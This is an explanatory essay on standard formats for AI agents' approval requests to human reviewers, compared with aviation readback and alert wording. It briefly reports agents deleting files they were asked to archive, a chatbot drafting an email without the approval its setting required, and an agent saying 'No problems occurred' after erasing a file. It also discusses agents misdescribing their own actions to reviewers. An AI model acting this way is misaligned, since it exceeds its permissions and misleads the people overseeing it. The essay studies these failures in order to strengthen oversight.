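# Standardized formats for AI agents' action requests to human reviewers

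## How an agent asks for approval, and what a fixed format could change

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It might search an inbox, edit a file, run a command on a server or send a payment. Many agents stop before a risky step and send a person, called the reviewer, an approval request, which is a message asking them to allow or deny the step.

Approval requests are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found runtime approval in 15 of 21 agent systems in real use. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and four asked for approval at least some of the time. They also saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though its setting read "Needs approval".

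Agents' requests for approval have no agreed format. They could follow rules like those in aviation, where pilots and controllers use standard phrases on the radio and repeat instructions back to each other. Whether such rules would help reviewers catch harmful actions depends a good deal on why reviewers miss those actions now.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a developer has rebuilt a small website and asks a coding agent to put the new version on the server. The agent's language model cannot run anything itself. Anthropic describes a cycle in which the model outputs a request for an action, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model continues. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls that program the harness.

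Each action the model asks for is a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its parts: an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input object that holds the parameters. When the tool is the command line, the input has three common fields: the command, a description and a time limit. For the website, the command might be this one:

```
rsync -a --delete ./site/ backup:/srv/www/
```

The harness now compares the call with its permission rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Read-only commands, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt. This command writes files, so in Manual mode the harness stops and asks. In Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a title naming the tool, a short description such as "Run the test suite", the command itself, and the question "Do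 you want to proceed?" The reviewer can answer yes, yes without being asked again for commands of this form, or no. Some prompts also offer yes with a switch to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions in the person's place.

The description is one of the parameters of the tool call, so the model whose action is under review also writes the plain-English line that a hurried reviewer will read first.

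Nothing runs until the reviewer answers. *Guardrails and human review* describes the same sequence for OpenAI's developer kit: the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, the application collects an approval or a rejection, and the same run resumes. Developers who build on Anthropic's kit can also let reviewers change the parameters before allowing the call, or refuse it and suggest an alternative. After an approval, the harness executes the command and passes the output to the model, which chooses its next step. A session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

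### Four things a protocol can restrict

A constrained protocol is an agreement that limits the words, sentence patterns or fields in a message, or the order in which messages are exchanged. It can impose any one of these limits without the others.

A limited vocabulary would give each permitted word one meaning. "Delete" would always mean permanent removal, and "archive" would mean that a copy survives. The distinction matters because Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents that deleted files users had asked them to archive or rename.

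A limit on sentence pattern restricts how words can be combined. For example, each sentence might have to describe one action, start with the verb and include the location. A version of English with restricted vocabulary, grammar or meaning is called a controlled natural language.

Required fields replace most of the prose in a request. The sender fills in a form, and software can block any form with a blank field. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes such a form for messages in which one agent hands work to another. It would have fields for the objective, the sending agent, the receiving agent, the delegated task and the context, so that human overseers don't need to read the raw data.

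The order of exchange determines who speaks when and what counts as a reply. Agent software already fixes who speaks when, because the action has to wait for the reviewer's answer, but that answer can be a single keypress. A stricter protocol could require a readback, in which the receiver repeats the message so the sender can check it. Before a deletion, for example, the reviewer might have to type the name of the folder the files will be deleted from.

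Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* that software checks the tool name and parameters in an agent's call against a schema, but the accompanying justification is usually free text. The justification can name the wrong resource, omit an external destination or understate the risk, and the call will still pass validation. A fixed format for approval requests would give human reviewers some of the structure that software already gets.

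### One command in four forms

The `rsync` program copies files between computers and transfers only the differences. In the developer's command, `-a` includes all subfolders and preserves details such as permissions and dates. The colon in `backup:/srv/www/` marks a folder on another machine, named "backup". The `--delete` option deletes files in the receiving folder that are not in the sending folder. If customers have uploaded photographs to the server that were never on the developer's laptop, the command will delete them. The manual page, *rsync(1)*, warns that the option "can be dangerous if used incorrectly" and recommends a trial run first.

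Even the slash after `site` affects what `rsync` deletes. Because the slash is there, `rsync` copies the folder's contents straight into `/srv/www/` and deletes everything else there. If it were missing, `rsync` would create a folder called `site` inside `/srv/www/` and delete files only in that folder.

The raw command is thus a complete and accurate statement of the request, for anyone who knows all this. Free prose is easier to read:

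> I'm going to copy the updated site files to the backup server.

Every word of that is true, and the deletion has vanished. A controlled English version might allow only a short list of verbs, one to a sentence, and require a separate sentence for each kind of change:

> COPY all new and changed files from ./site/ to /srv/www/ on "backup". REPLACE the old versions of changed files. DELETE all files in /srv/www/ that are not in ./site/.

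A structured summary puts the same facts in fixed fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Copy files |
| From | ./site/ on this computer |
| To | /srv/www/ on the server "backup" |
| Overwrites | Files there that differ from the local copy, even newer ones |
| Deletes | Every file in /srv/www/ that ./site/ lacks |
| Can it be undone? | No; the command keeps no backup copies |

The last two forms differ in how they can fail. An agent can write correct controlled English but leave out the third sentence, and a reader who does not know `rsync` will see nothing wrong. With a mandatory "Deletes" field, the agent must either disclose the deletion or write "nothing", which is a false statement that somebody can check.

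The form also has drawbacks. It is much longer than the command, and for most requests the "Deletes" entry will read "nothing". Somebody must choose the fields in advance, and a form designed around files would have nowhere to show that an email goes to two thousand people.

### Three ways a review can fail

A reviewer who allows the `rsync` command and loses the photographs may have misunderstood a true description, not paid attention to it, or read a false one. A format affects each case differently.

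A fixed format is most likely to help when reviewers misunderstand what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that an uninformative approval prompt contributed in 31 of them. Some of these prompts showed a long generated script, while others showed only a short command such as `python3 setup.py`. That command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

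Experimental evidence also suggests that better content helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, with 20 people using each of four displays. Half the requests were harmful. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact parameters of the tool call lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The last display contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and gave their combined consequence in a single statement. With this display, participants approved 24.2%.

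Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The adjusted reduction from arranging the same information better was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. This comparison isolates the effect of format, and 20 people per display were too few to settle whether format alone helps. The median decision took about twice as long with the fullest display as with the conventional prompt, 33.2 seconds against 16.3.

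The study's central example shows a limit of any form that covers only the next action. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals and nothing else. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and a summary of the pending email could be correct in every field, but the reviewer also needs to know where the file came from.

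In 80 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues traced part of the cause to automatic approval. Users had turned off approval requests, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. Better wording can't help users who never see the requests. Those who still see them may habituate, paying less attention after repeated exposure. A fixed layout might help a little, because users learn where to find the deletion entry, but people also get used to messages that look the same. Requiring a reply would make users engage with some of the content, but it would also slow each request and make them more tempted to turn requests off.

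Asking less often is probably the more promising remedy. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals. It advises letting read-only operations run without approval, asking one reviewer about low-risk changes, and keeping stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This advice would work however the requests are worded, because it concerns when to ask.

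**False descriptions.** A faithful description matches what the action will do. The free-prose version of the `rsync` request is unfaithful because of what it omits, but a model can also write something untrue. One agent in the collection of Zhong and colleagues reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. That was a report on a completed action, but a model can also misdescribe an action when requesting approval for it.

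No format can make a statement true. If anything, a tidy table may lend a false entry some authority. What fixed fields can do is make the statement checkable by software. Zhu and Wang have the agent declare the operation, the resources, the destination, the risk and any numerical bounds, and a server compares these claims with facts that it holds independently. For a number, such as how many records an action touches, the check passes only if

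actual number ≤ declared number ≤ number the user's request permits.

Suppose the user permitted at most 10 deletions and the command would remove 212 files. An agent that declares 10 deletions fails the check because the command would remove more than that, and one that declares 212 fails because it exceeds the user's limit. The check rejects contradictory requests and sends those with missing or uncertain facts to a person. In 136 test scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, it let through none of the 96 hard contradictions. This shows that the software follows its own rules, but not whether reviewers understand the result.

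Hossain and colleagues fill their display from a recorder that logs the actual calls, rather than from the agent's account. Either approach needs an independent source of facts. A trial run of `rsync` can list the deletions. But nobody can tell what `python3 setup.py` will delete by reading the command, so the "Deletes" field should say "unknown".

### Counting what reviewers catch

Three numbers describe how well a review works. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that reviewers block, and the harmful actions they don't block are misses. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that reviewers block.

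In an invented example, an agent sends 1,000 approval requests, 20 of them harmful (a prevalence of 2%). The reviewer blocks 14 of the 20. This 70% catch rate is well above the low rates that experiments have found for people approving coding agents' commands. The reviewer also blocks 5% of the 980 harmless requests, or 49.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14 | 6 | 20 |
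| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Of the 63 blocks, 14 (22%) are correct. The other 49 stop legitimate work, even though the reviewer wrongly blocks only one harmless request in twenty, because there are so many harmless requests. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since this reviewer decides 94.5% of cases correctly, while someone who approves everything without looking scores 98%.

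With prevalence p, catch rate c and false-block rate f, the share of blocks that are correct is

c × p ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p)).

The formula can be used to estimate how a laboratory result would change in ordinary use. With the fullest display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants blocked 91 of 120 harmful requests and 17 of 120 harmless ones, so 84% of their blocks were correct. If the prevalence of harmful requests were 2%, the same catch rate and false-block rate would make only about 10% of blocks correct. The conventional prompt gives almost the same shares, 84% and 10%, although its catch rate was 45% against 76% for the fullest display, because its users also blocked fewer harmless requests. A trial of a new format therefore has to report the catch rate, the false-block rate and the prevalence.

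Carrying the rates over like this also assumes that people stay as alert when one request in fifty is harmful as when one in two is. Hossain and colleagues doubt this, and expect habituation to become the main risk once violations are rare. Their participants each saw 14 requests, including two for practice.

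## Air traffic radio: standard phrases and readback

Pilots and air traffic controllers have used a constrained radio protocol for decades, mainly to guard against mishearing. A controller directs many aircraft over one shared frequency, where reception can be poor and only one person can talk at a time. A single misheard digit can put two aircraft at the same altitude. Researchers have counted the protocol's failures in hundreds of hours of recordings.

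### The rules of an exchange

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes standard phrases for international flying. Controllers in the United States follow a similar rulebook from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Some words have a single fixed meaning. "Roger" means only that the speaker has received the whole message. Pilots say "affirm" or "affirmative" to mean yes, "wilco" (will comply) if they will carry out an instruction, and "unable" if they can't. Controllers speak most numbers digit by digit, so 17,000 feet is "one seven thousand", and they pronounce nine as "niner" so that nobody mistakes it for five.

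The order of elements is also largely fixed. An instruction opens with the aircraft's call sign, usually the airline's name and the flight number, so that the right crew knows to listen. The action, a label and a number follow, as in "turn left heading two one zero". *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) calls words such as "heading" and "knots" anchors. Without an anchor, "three five zero" could be a heading, an altitude or a speed.

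The pilot then repeats the instruction. ICAO requires pilots to read back the parts that matter for safety, including runways, altitudes, headings and speeds. The FAA's rulebook requires controllers to check any readback for accuracy and completeness. However, it is stricter for controllers than for pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1997), pilots did not have to use the standard phrases that the FAA had set for controllers.

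*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) includes an example of a clearance (an instruction or permission from a controller) and its reply. "Ownship" replaces the airline's name.

| Element | Controller | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Call sign | Ownship 6410 (spoken first) | Ownship 6410 (spoken last) |
| Speed | "resume normal speed" | "normal speed" |
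| Altitude | "climb maintain flight level two three zero" | "up to flight level two four zero" |

A controller tells a pilot to climb to flight level 230, roughly 23,000 feet, and the pilot answers "up to" 24,000. Saying "up to" instead of "climb" is harmless, but the wrong digit could send the aircraft into another aircraft's path. The readback gives the controller a chance to catch the mistake, which a reply of only "roger" would have hidden. A controller who notices it will repeat the correct level and wait for a second readback. Researchers call a failure to notice it a hearback error.

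### Tenerife and the word "take-off"

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The crew of one, a KLM aircraft, had received a route clearance, which specified where to fly after departure, but no permission to take off. The co-pilot read the route back and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller apparently understood that the aircraft was in position and waiting, when it was already rolling.

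The controller answered "OK", then told the crew to stand by. At the same moment, the crew of the other aircraft, a Pan Am flight, radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard mostly a squeal.

Under the later rule, controllers and pilots say "take-off" only when giving, repeating or canceling permission to take off. At other times they say "departure". The change removed one ambiguity, and reserving "delete" for a single meaning would do the same in an agent's requests. It is unclear whether the rule would have prevented the collision, because the fog, the blocked message and the captain's belief that the runway was clear would have remained.

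### How many wrong readbacks controllers catch

In the 1990s the FAA sponsored studies of tapes from ordinary traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight centers that direct aircraft between airports. Pilots answered 71% of the 3,576 clearances on the tapes with a full readback and 12% with a partial one. They made 27 readback errors, fewer than one per hundred clearances, and controllers missed three of them.

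In one of the three, the controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet and the pilot read back 2,000. The controller went on to give the local altimeter setting without correcting the error. Another pilot read back a speed of 200 knots as 300 and got the altimeter setting wrong in the same reply. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but not the speed.

Pilots were less strict about readback when talking to airport towers. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined 8,444 messages from ten towers and found that pilots gave a full readback to only 28% of them. They answered about a third with only an acknowledgment or a microphone click. Controllers missed seven of the pilots' 19 readback errors.

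*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) compares the tape studies. Controllers corrected 89% of wrong readbacks from aircraft flying between airports, 63% in the tower, 60% on approach frequencies and 50% on ground frequencies, where they direct taxiing aircraft. Some of these percentages come from very small counts, so the ranking may not be reliable.

Still, a controller listening to readbacks does much the same job as a reviewer reading approval requests. Fewer than 1% of readbacks contain an error, and controllers catch between half and nine tenths of those errors. They are trained professionals who know how serious a missed error can be. Cardosi and colleagues think the rarity of errors is part of the problem, because a controller who hears a correct readback more than 99% of the time comes to expect one.

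### When the format is stricter than the job

Ten years later, controllers seemed to be catching a much smaller share of readback errors. Prinzo and colleagues analyzed 52 hours of tape from the five busiest approach facilities in the contiguous United States. They paired 11,159 controller messages with the pilots' replies and found 723 readback errors. Controllers corrected 58 of them, or 8%.

Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Prinzo and colleagues compared each reply with the FAA's prescribed wording, and nearly two thirds of the errors were omissions. For example, a pilot told to fly at "one eight zero knots" might answer "eighty knots". No airliner on approach can fly that slowly, so the controller has little reason to object. Researchers who sit beside controllers often hear them whisper "close enough". Under a more lenient count, 1.3% of readbacks contained an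 error.

Controllers corrected fewer than 2% of omissions but 30% of the cases in which a pilot replaced one number with another, so the breakdown by type is more informative than the 8%. They evidently focused on the errors that mattered, but still left 70% of the wrong numbers uncorrected. Some of those may also have been harmless, since the controller could see the aircraft's position and height on a screen.

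In the later study of traffic between airports, Prinzo and colleagues judged 71% of readbacks faulty by the strict standard, mostly because an anchor word was missing. When so many readbacks break a rule, usually without consequences, another violation does little to alert the listener. An approval form that warned about every unusual phrase would have the same weakness.

Sometimes, though, the only problem is a missing label. Cardosi and colleagues quote a controller who had told an aircraft to turn to heading 270. The pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took both numbers for headings, but the pilot meant altitudes, which one extra word in the reply would have made clear. The pilot descended from 31,000 feet to 27,000 and came too close to other traffic.

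Longer messages can also lead to more readback errors. In the approach tapes, pilots made errors in 3.8% of readbacks when the message covered one topic, such as altitude or speed, 6.1% for two topics, 8.5% for three and 25.7% for four. The effect appeared only for aircraft coming in to land, when crews are busiest. Length had little effect in the tower tapes, and Cardosi suggests that pilots there often know roughly what the controller is about to say. For traffic between airports, Prinzo and colleagues recommend no more than three topics per message.

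### Three ways the loop breaks

Tapes contain too few errors to show why they happen, so Cardosi and colleagues studied reports that pilots and controllers filed voluntarily between 1991 and 1996. They found 407 communication errors in 386 reports.

In 47% of the errors, the pilot read the message back incorrectly and the controller did not correct it. In another 25%, the pilot gave no readback. In one case, a crew asked to fly directly to a navigation beacon. The controller replied with the standard word "unable", but a pilot heard "when able". The first officer answered with only the flight number instead of reading the message back, so the controller had no chance to correct the mistake.

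In most of a further 18%, the pilot correctly read back a message that was itself wrong. One controller meant to assign a heading of 050 degrees, said 200, heard 200 in reply and did not notice the mistake. Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to compare the readback with their written record of the flight. This check fails if the record contains the same mistake, as it did for a controller who had also entered the wrong altitude in the computer.

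These percentages cover only the errors people chose to report, usually because something had gone wrong. They don't measure how often each type occurs in daily traffic, where controllers correct most wrong readbacks and nobody files a report.

Hearing what one expected to hear was a factor in 13% of the reports, second only to similar call signs at 15%. On one tower tape, a controller changed a pilot's runway to 16 left, pausing before the words "change runway", and the pilot read back 16 right. Standard wording could not have prevented this, since the instruction was already clear. Cardosi and colleagues recommend stressing whatever differs from the pilot's expectations, for example by saying the new runway twice.

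### Does the wording make flying safer?

None of these tape studies compares crews who use standard phrases with similar crews who don't, so they don't establish that the phrases caused the low error rates. The phrases also came with licensing, recurrent training, radar and a professional culture of punishing sloppiness. Any of these could account for much of the low error rates.

Cardosi checked whether nonstandard wording accompanied the errors, and noted it in three of the 27 errors between airports and none of the 97 errors and requests for repeats at the towers. These counts are very weak evidence for or against standard phrases. The samples were small, and Cardosi did not count how often people used nonstandard wording without an error, so the error rates for standard and nonstandard wording can't be compared. The International Air Transport Association surveyed 2,070 pilots and 568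 controllers about phraseology, but people's recollections can't establish how often a loose phrase causes an error.

The case for readback is stronger, because the tapes include controllers correcting altitudes that pilots read back wrong, and each correction stops a specific error. Counting errors before and after pilots adopt fuller readbacks would be a poor test, though, because a pilot who repeats more of the message also gives researchers more chances to hear a mistake. On approach frequencies, Prinzo and colleagues found that full readbacks had risen from 60% of replies in a 1996 study to 83%, while the error rate under lenient scoring went up by 0.3 points.

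Experiments can isolate the effect of format. The FAA had begun to let controllers say an altitude digit by digit and then repeat it as a grouped number, such as "seventeen thousand". According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1998), the change was based on controllers' intuition that grouped numbers are easier to grasp. *Say Again?* (Bürki-Cohen, 1995) tested that intuition with 24 airline pilots, who listened to recorded clearances containing three to five items, read each one back and entered the values on a mock control panel. They heard the numbers digit by digit, grouped or, for altitudes and radio frequencies, both ways in succession.

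When clearances contained five items, pilots got about 4% of the grouped information wrong, significantly more than with the other two formats. When they heard a number both ways, errors did not increase as the clearances grew longer. So the controllers were right to repeat the number, but grouping alone did not help.

Speed was an exception, with fewer errors and requests for repeats combined when pilots heard grouped numbers. About a tenth of the speed errors were confusions with headings, which the recordings always gave digit by digit, and Bürki-Cohen suggests that making the two sound different may help pilots tell them apart. The best way to present a number may therefore depend on the other numbers around it. A designer of approval forms could similarly make a file count look different from a sum of money.

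The simulator study *Improving Pilot/Air Traffic Control Voice Communication in General Aviation* tested 12 pilots per format and found only limited evidence that grouping helps memory.

Delivery can matter as much as wording. In another laboratory test by Bürki-Cohen, which Cardosi and colleagues describe, the same controller read the same complex clearances at two speeds. Errors and requests for repeats rose from 5% of instructions at 156 words a minute to 12% at 210.

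PsyPost's *Study sheds light on the role of language background in miscommunication* describes an analysis of 18 hours of radio traffic at Sydney's main airport. Among pilots who spoke English as a second language, words caused errors more often than numbers did. A small fixed vocabulary ought to help these pilots most, though this is a guess. Grouped numbers, however, may confuse pilots whose own languages group digits differently, according to Bürki-Cohen's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1995).

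### From the radio to the approval request

An approval request resembles a pilot's readback. A user gives an agent a task, the agent states what it is about to do, and the user, now in the controller's position as reviewer, compares the statement with what they meant. A reviewer who approves the deletion of the wrong folder makes a hearback error, which is a failure to catch an incorrect readback.

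Several aviation practices fit action requests. A request can cover a few changes at a time and label every number. It can give the most prominence to anything that departs from the user's instructions, because reviewers tend to miss what they don't expect. It can also show the original instruction beside the proposed action, so that the reviewer can compare them as a controller checks a readback against the flight's written record. The evidence for short messages comes from speech, however. Length probably matters less on a screen, which a reviewer can reread, though a hurried reviewer may still skip more of a long request.

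Requiring reviewers to repeat part of a request is less promising than it looks. Typing a folder's name before a deletion proves only that the reviewer copied the name, not that it is the right folder. Similarly, the pilot's correct readback of "200" didn't prove that the controller had meant 200. A comprehension question would demand more of the reviewer than copying.

Other parts of the radio protocol depend on conditions that agents and reviewers lack. Prinzo and colleagues could sort the instructions they scored into ten topics, but a single shell command can do almost anything. Pilots and controllers train for years, whereas most reviewers get no training. The standard phrases are mainly meant to prevent mishearing, which hardly arises when people read requests on a screen. Pilots and controllers also avoid it when they exchange text messages over data link.

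Pilots and controllers also want the same outcome, so a pilot who reads back the wrong altitude hopes the controller will notice. An agent that misdescribes its own command gives the reviewer a clear, well-formed statement with no visible discrepancy. If the reviewer repeated that statement word for word, it would only confirm the false description.

Controllers have a second check after readback. If a pilot cleared to 23,000 feet keeps climbing past that altitude, the controller can see this on radar and step in while there is still time. A person reviewing an AI agent's requests may not have a second chance to catch an error, because a deleted folder may be gone before anyone looks.

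## Messages from machines to pilots: collision alerts and data link

Like approval requests from AI agents, two kinds of message that pilots must act on come from software. One is a recorded voice that warns of a collision, and the other is an air traffic control instruction that arrives as text. Crews have misunderstood both, even though standards bodies chose the wording in advance and neither depends on hearing a person over a noisy radio.

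### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their altitude. It estimates how soon another aircraft will be closest by dividing the distance between the two by the speed at which the gap is closing. If that time is short enough, the system issues a resolution advisory, usually a spoken instruction to change the aircraft's vertical speed. The vertical speed gauge marks the speeds to avoid in red and the speeds to fly in green. Pilots are expected to begin responding within five seconds, and they must follow the advisory even if it contradicts an air traffic controller.

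Controllers routinely let one aircraft climb to a level 1,000 feet below another. If it climbs fast, TCAS may predict a collision, because the calculation doesn't include the crew's plan to level off. It then issues an advisory to climb more slowly. In an early version, the spoken advisory was "Reduce climb, reduce climb". Arino, Vallauri and colleagues (2007) explain in *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* that some crews apparently missed the word "reduce" and took the rest as an order to climb. Version 7.0, which Europe required from 2000, used "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" for both climbs and descents. This removed the word "climb" but didn't tell crews which way to adjust.

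In March 2003 an Airbus A320 was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards 26,000 feet, with another aircraft level at 27,000. TCAS issued an instruction to climb at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. The pilot increased the climb rate to more than 7,000 and went through the level where the other aircraft had been flying. The two passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally.

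EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, found at least 12 wrong-way responses in 14 months of monitoring. Arino and colleagues counted 15 in French airspace in 2004 and 2005, or about four per million flight hours. They estimated that such errors would cause one collision in Europe every 15 years, five times the tolerable rate for equipment-related hazards. The estimate is rough because it is based on the average distances at which those 15 pairs of aircraft passed each other.

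### The phrase and the gauge

The vague phrase was not the only reason pilots went the wrong way. They heard the same "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" whether the limit was 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute. In one European airline's flight recordings, pilots went the wrong way in fewer than 1% of cases when the limit was 0 and in 4 to 7% when it was one of the other three, a difference the wording can't explain.

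The gauge can probably lead pilots to pull the stick when they should push it. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and the limit is 1,000. The green area then lies above zero, among the climbing speeds, but the pilot has to push the stick forward to slow the climb. The green area also lies above zero with the advisory "Climb, climb", when the pilot has to pull. Pilots who had learned to pull when they saw green above zero would also pull at the 1,000-foot limit and climb faster. When the limit is 0, the green area lies below zero and pushing is correct.

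Pilots might have followed a clearer phrase over their reading of the gauge. Airlines taught them in training that "adjust means reduce", but the errors continued. *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009), issued by the European regulator EASA, reminded crews that the phrase always required a reduction. It also told them to check the display, which had misled many of them.

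### Trying out "Level off"

Arino and colleagues proposed replacing all four limits with a single advisory, "Level off, level off", which always means 0 feet a minute. The proposal changed the maneuver and the gauge as well as the wording.

France's air navigation service tried the new "Level off" advisory in a simulator in May 2006 with 14 pilots and 12 controllers, none of whom knew what the trial was about. At first only about 10% of the pilots clearly made out the new words, partly because the simulator reproduced the alert poorly, but the pilots flew the maneuver correctly. In a separate test on a personal computer, pilots responded to the old and new advisories with and without the display. Without it, about half did not react to the old advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and responses to "Level off" were more consistent. With the display, responses to the two phrases were similar.

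A working group at RTCA, the American body that sets the TCAS standard, complained that the simulator flights had not compared the old advisory with the new one. Airbus and the French service therefore ran a second trial, in which 19 pilots from seven airlines flew between Paris and Frankfurt in an A320 simulator and received up to seven advisories each. When the pilots were asked afterwards what the old advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", required, only eight said they should reduce their vertical speed. One answered "either climb or descend". During the flights, a native English speaker responded to the old advisory by descending faster, until the other pilot intervened.

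Nineteen pilots are too few to show that an error rate of around 5% has fallen, but their reaction times are more informative. They began responding to "Level off" after 2.2 seconds on average, compared with about three seconds for most of the old advisories. One old advisory, an order to stop descending, had the same display as the new alert, yet pilots reacted about a second faster to the new words. This is the best evidence that the wording itself helped, although the pilots knew they would receive a new alert. Eighteen of the 19 preferred the new alert, and the other had no preference.

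A single advisory is less flexible than four. Aircraft that obey it may level off hundreds of feet short of their assigned altitude, where they could conflict with other aircraft. Arino and colleagues looked for such conflicts in six months of radar data from Boston and found none. In computer simulations, the change lowered the overall risk of collision but raised it slightly in the rare cases where an aircraft had threats above and below at once.

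According to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, Europe required version 7.1 in new aircraft from March 2012 and in older ones by December 2015, more than 12 years after the A320 incident.

### What radar showed after the change

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from busy European airspace. Of the 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, 759 were "Level off". By one scoring method, pilots were doing the opposite of what the advisory instructed after eight seconds in 42% of the "Level off" cases.

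Most of the 42% were late responses, so the figure makes the new phrase look worse than it was. The method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one and ignored its initial vertical speed. An aircraft that was slowing its climb but had not yet leveled off could therefore count as "opposite". For climbing aircraft, the share fell from 42% at eight seconds to 14% at 16. A second method counted a response as opposite only if the vertical speed had changed in the wrong direction, and it found one such response among the 759.

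One in 759, or about 0.13%, is far below the 4 to 7% that the airline had recorded for three of the old limits. The two figures come from different kinds of data, and the radar study would miss a pilot who corrected a mistake within eight seconds. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that the redesign worked, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the phrase and how much from the gauge.

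Some crews still respond incorrectly. EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes a crew that reacted to "Level off" by descending faster, at up to 2,700 feet a minute. The crew did not realize their mistake, which was discovered only in the investigation.

Clear wording also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. "Climb, climb" is hard to misunderstand, but even by the second, more lenient method, pilots were properly following only 30% of those advisories after eight seconds. Pilots in level flight received 22 of these advisories and made no measurable response to 15. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons.

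### Clearances by text

Controllers can also send instructions as text, through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). This is especially useful over oceans, where voice radio is often poor. The controller chooses from a set of numbered templates and fills in the blanks. Template 20 is an order to climb to a stated level, and template 21, "AT [time] CLIMB TO [level]", adds a time.

The crew answer WILCO or UNABLE, as on the radio. If they need more time, they answer STANDBY, which leaves the message open. Unlike a spoken readback, a WILCO can't reveal that the crew have misunderstood the instruction.

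Conditional clearances, which depend on a time or a place, have caused particular trouble. The following messages use the same level, and the last two use the same time:

| Message | What the crew must do |
|---|---|
| CLIMB TO F390 | Start climbing to 39,000 feet now |
| AT 1325 CLIMB TO F390 | Stay at the present level until 13:25, then start climbing |
| CLIMB TO REACH F390 BY 1325 | Be level at 39,000 feet no later than 13:25 |

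"AT" sets the earliest start and "BY" sets the latest finish. A crew that begins climbing at 13:10 may be obeying the third message but would violate the second, and could climb into traffic that the controller expected to be gone by 13:25. The spoken phrases don't help, because the voice version of the third message contains "at or before 1325".

ICAO's *NAT OPS Bulletin 2010-012* (2010), which covers the North Atlantic, included extra guidance on how to read "AT" and "BY". IFALPA's *CPDLC clarification* explained exactly what individual templates were intended to mean, and ICAO's *Oceanic Errors Safety Bulletin* (2011) paired example clearances with the action expected of crews. ICAO's *Oceanic Errors Safety Bulletin* (2021) still listed conditional clearances as a focus area for altitude errors. Explaining the templates had evidently not solved the problem, though error reports can't show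 how often crews misread these clearances.

Changing the word order may help more. IFALPA's *Navigational errors on the North Atlantic* gives an example that begins "Maintain FL330. After passing 20W climb to FL350." The aircraft is already at flight level 330, but the seemingly redundant first sentence means that a crew that reads no further will stay there. A crew that overlooks "AT 1325" in "AT 1325 CLIMB TO F390", however, will climb at once. An agent's request could use the same order: "KEEP all the old files until the backup has finished. Then DELETE them."

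Software can also check the condition, because the template stores it in a separate field. Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes a flight computer that tracks up to three accepted conditional clearances. If the crew select a new altitude more than 150 feet from the current one before the condition is met, the computer displays "CLEARANCE COND NOT MET". An agent's harness could go further and block an approved deletion until the backup had finished.

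Other mistakes come from how messages appear on the screen. If a crew asks to climb and the controller replies STANDBY, the reply may appear on the same screen as the request. A later revision of ICAO's *Oceanic Errors Safety Bulletin* warns crews not to mistake their own request for a clearance. A tired pilot who sees "climb" beside an official reply could easily read it as permission.

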